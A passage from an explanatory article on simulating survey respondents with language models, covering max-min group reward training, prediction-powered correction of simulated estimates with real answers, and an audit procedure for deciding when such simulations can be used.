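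Their remedy fits a separate reward $r_g$ for each group and trains the policy for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This protects small groups but not people who disagree with their own group, because each group's preference is an average over its members. Suppose that 60% of women and 70% of men prefer response $a$ to response $b$. The reward for women gives $a$ a lead of 0.41, and the reward for men gives it a lead of 0.85. If each group's two scores average zero, women get the lower reward whenever the policy favors $a$, so the policy trains on the women's reward. With equal starting odds and a $\beta$ of 0.1, it gives $a$ 98.3% of the time, exactly as if it had trained on women alone. The 40% of women and 30% of men who prefer $b$ almost never get it, and the objective doesn't penalize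 this because both groups do well on average.

How much this matters depends on how the groups are chosen. Chakraborty and colleagues' method infers them from patterns in the comparisons, so women who prefer $b$ could be grouped with men who also prefer it, if they make similar choices on many other requests. This can't happen if a developer defines the groups by sex or race in advance.

Max-min training has another weakness. It compares the levels of the groups' rewards, but preference comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding a constant to the men's reward can change which group counts as worst off. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale for the groups, which they can't determine from the preference data.

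### Correcting the results with real answers

Instead of improving the model, a researcher can measure its error on a small sample of real people and subtract it. The method, called prediction-powered inference, needs the model's answers for everyone in a large sample and real answers from some people outside it. The model also answers for those people, so the researcher can compare the two. The corrected estimate is

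$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\bar m_{\text{large}}+\left(\bar y-\lambda\,\bar m_{\text{small}}\right)$$

where $\bar m_{\text{large}}$ is the model's average for the large sample, $\bar m_{\text{small}}$ is its average for the people who really answered, and $\bar y$ is those people's actual average. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate depends on the model.

Suppose that a model puts support for a policy at 90% among 10,000 simulated women. A researcher then asks 100 real women, and 58 support it. The model had predicted that 88 of those 100 would, so it overestimated their support by 30 points. With $\lambda$ at 1, the corrected estimate is $90-30=60\%$. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, it is $18+(58-17.6)=58.4\%$, close to the 58% among the women surveyed.

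The best weight depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With a very large simulated sample and the best $\lambda$, $n$ real answers are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's answers and the real ones. At the correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, 100 real answers become worth 104. At 0.44, the correlation of the regression in the European study, they would be worth 124.

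Krsteski and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. On their three questions, uncorrected simulations were off by 35% to 86% on average, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 real answers reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. But the simulation never added more than 14% to the precision of the human sample, and the best method added 7% on average. The average values of $\lambda$ were only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied almost entirely on the real answers. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 made the estimates less precise than the 100 answers alone. Correction therefore works very well at keeping a bad simulation from distorting the estimates, but it doesn't make the simulation very useful.

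A correction for the whole population can also miss errors within groups. If a caricature puts two equal groups at 90% and 10% instead of 60% and 40%, the average is still 50%, so the correction would leave both groups wrong. In the dietary survey, Krsteski and colleagues corrected everyone by the same overall amount, which can't change the difference between women and men. The error fell for six of the seven groups they examined, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%).

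Correcting each group separately would fix this, but it takes many more people. With 100 real answers from the 60% group and 100 from the 40% group, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 740 people per group, or slightly fewer if the model's predictions are also used.

Even a partial set of real answers can make the simulation unnecessary. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had two models each answer questions about the use of digital services, such as streaming and generative AI, as about 8,000 personas. They used 30% of a national survey to correct the results for 14 combinations of sex and age, and tested the correction on the rest. The average error fell from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 15.1 to 4.4 points for EXAONE, a Korean model. But the same 30% of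 the survey, without any simulation, had an average error of only 3.6 points.

The corrected simulation was more accurate than a careful estimate from real answers only when there were fewer than about 250 to 860 real answers, and then by at most 2.3 points. The two models needed different corrections because Gemini exaggerated the effect of age, while EXAONE tended to produce too many yes answers. A correction learned from one year's survey reduced the error the next year, but not enough to beat reusing the old survey results.

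Correction applies to a particular estimate, such as the share of women who support a policy. Krsteski and colleagues note that the simulated answers remain wrong, so a researcher who uses them for another purpose needs another correction. They also found that, with 1,000 real answers, using about 200 for fine-tuning and the rest for correction gave the least bias, although they tested this only on the dietary survey.

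### An audit before use

None of these remedies works well enough to trust without testing it on the population and type of question of interest. Wang, Shan and Ku, Chen and colleagues, and Verasight each propose parts of such a test, and these parts can be combined.

The audit starts with real answers that the model hasn't seen. These should be answers to questions left out of any fine-tuning entirely, preferably recent ones, since old survey results may be in the training text. Each group in the final report needs enough respondents for a stable estimate. To estimate how accurate a simulation could reasonably be, Verasight calculated a "sampling floor" by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from its real data and measuring how far each draw differed from the full results. The same calculation within each group shows how much of a model's apparent error could be due to chance. The simulated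 sample should be as large as the real one, because small samples inflate both eta-squared and the gap between the highest and lowest groups.

The next step is to compare the model with methods that don't need a language model. For individual answers, the baseline is a demographic lookup table like the one Chen and colleagues built from half of the respondents and tested on the other half. The table uses a broader group when too few people match a profile. For groups, the baseline is the survey's overall average. Unusable outputs should count as failures. When Chen and colleagues counted them that way, Llama 8B's accuracy with probabilities on the US questions fell from 51% to 22%.

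An audit should score the spread within groups separately from the gaps between them, because a model that shrinks the gaps can still beat the average. The within-group variance ratio measures spread. Wang, Shan and Ku recommend counting how many real differences between groups the model reproduces, misses and reverses, separately for each attribute and type of question. An auditor should also count large simulated gaps between groups that hardly differ, as Chen and colleagues did.

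Next, the auditor gives each simulated person someone else's demographic profile at random, while keeping the person's own earlier answers. Wang, Shan and Ku compared the results with those from the right profile and from no profile. In the Pew survey, the median model reproduced 42% of the real group differences with the right profile, 23% with none and 12% with the wrong one. But the wrong profile improved the overall distribution of answers about as much as the right one did. When the researchers also removed the earlier answers, either profile improved the overall distribution by 8 to 10 points, but the models reproduced only about 1% of the group differences with the wrong one. So if adding personas improves the overall distribution, that is not evidence that the model has matched opinions to the right people.

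The same run allows the regrouping test, which checks whether the model follows demographic labels. The standard for comparison is a statistical model given the same inputs. The test needs each person's earlier answers, because a model given only demographics has nothing else to follow.

Finally, the organization decides separately for each kind of estimate whether to allow its use. It should set the acceptable error before seeing the scores, because a failed result is easy to excuse afterwards.

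| Estimate | Reasonable condition for using it |
|---|---|
| Overall result | Error close to the sampling floor, including on recent questions |
| One person's answer | More accurate than the demographic lookup |
| A group's average | More accurate than the survey's overall average, for that group |
| Difference between two groups | Right direction and roughly the right size for that attribute and type of question, with few invented gaps |
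| Disagreement within a group | Within-group variance close to the human level, and no sizable minority missing |

The decision also covers what to put in the prompt. Wang, Shan and Ku recommend using the least personal data that meets the requirement. If a profile doesn't improve an estimate, there is no reason to include it. In the Pew survey's public file, four demographic fields uniquely identify 0.1% of respondents. Adding the eight earlier answers used in the prompt raises that to 90%.

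A model that passes the audit can still fail later. The audit uses questions that people have already answered. Wang, Shan and Ku expect models to depend more on labels when the questions are new, because a person's earlier answers may be less informative. Opinions also change, and Kim and Cho's correction lost much of its value within a year. When a decision depends on how a particular group answers a new question, the organization still has to ask some members of that group.
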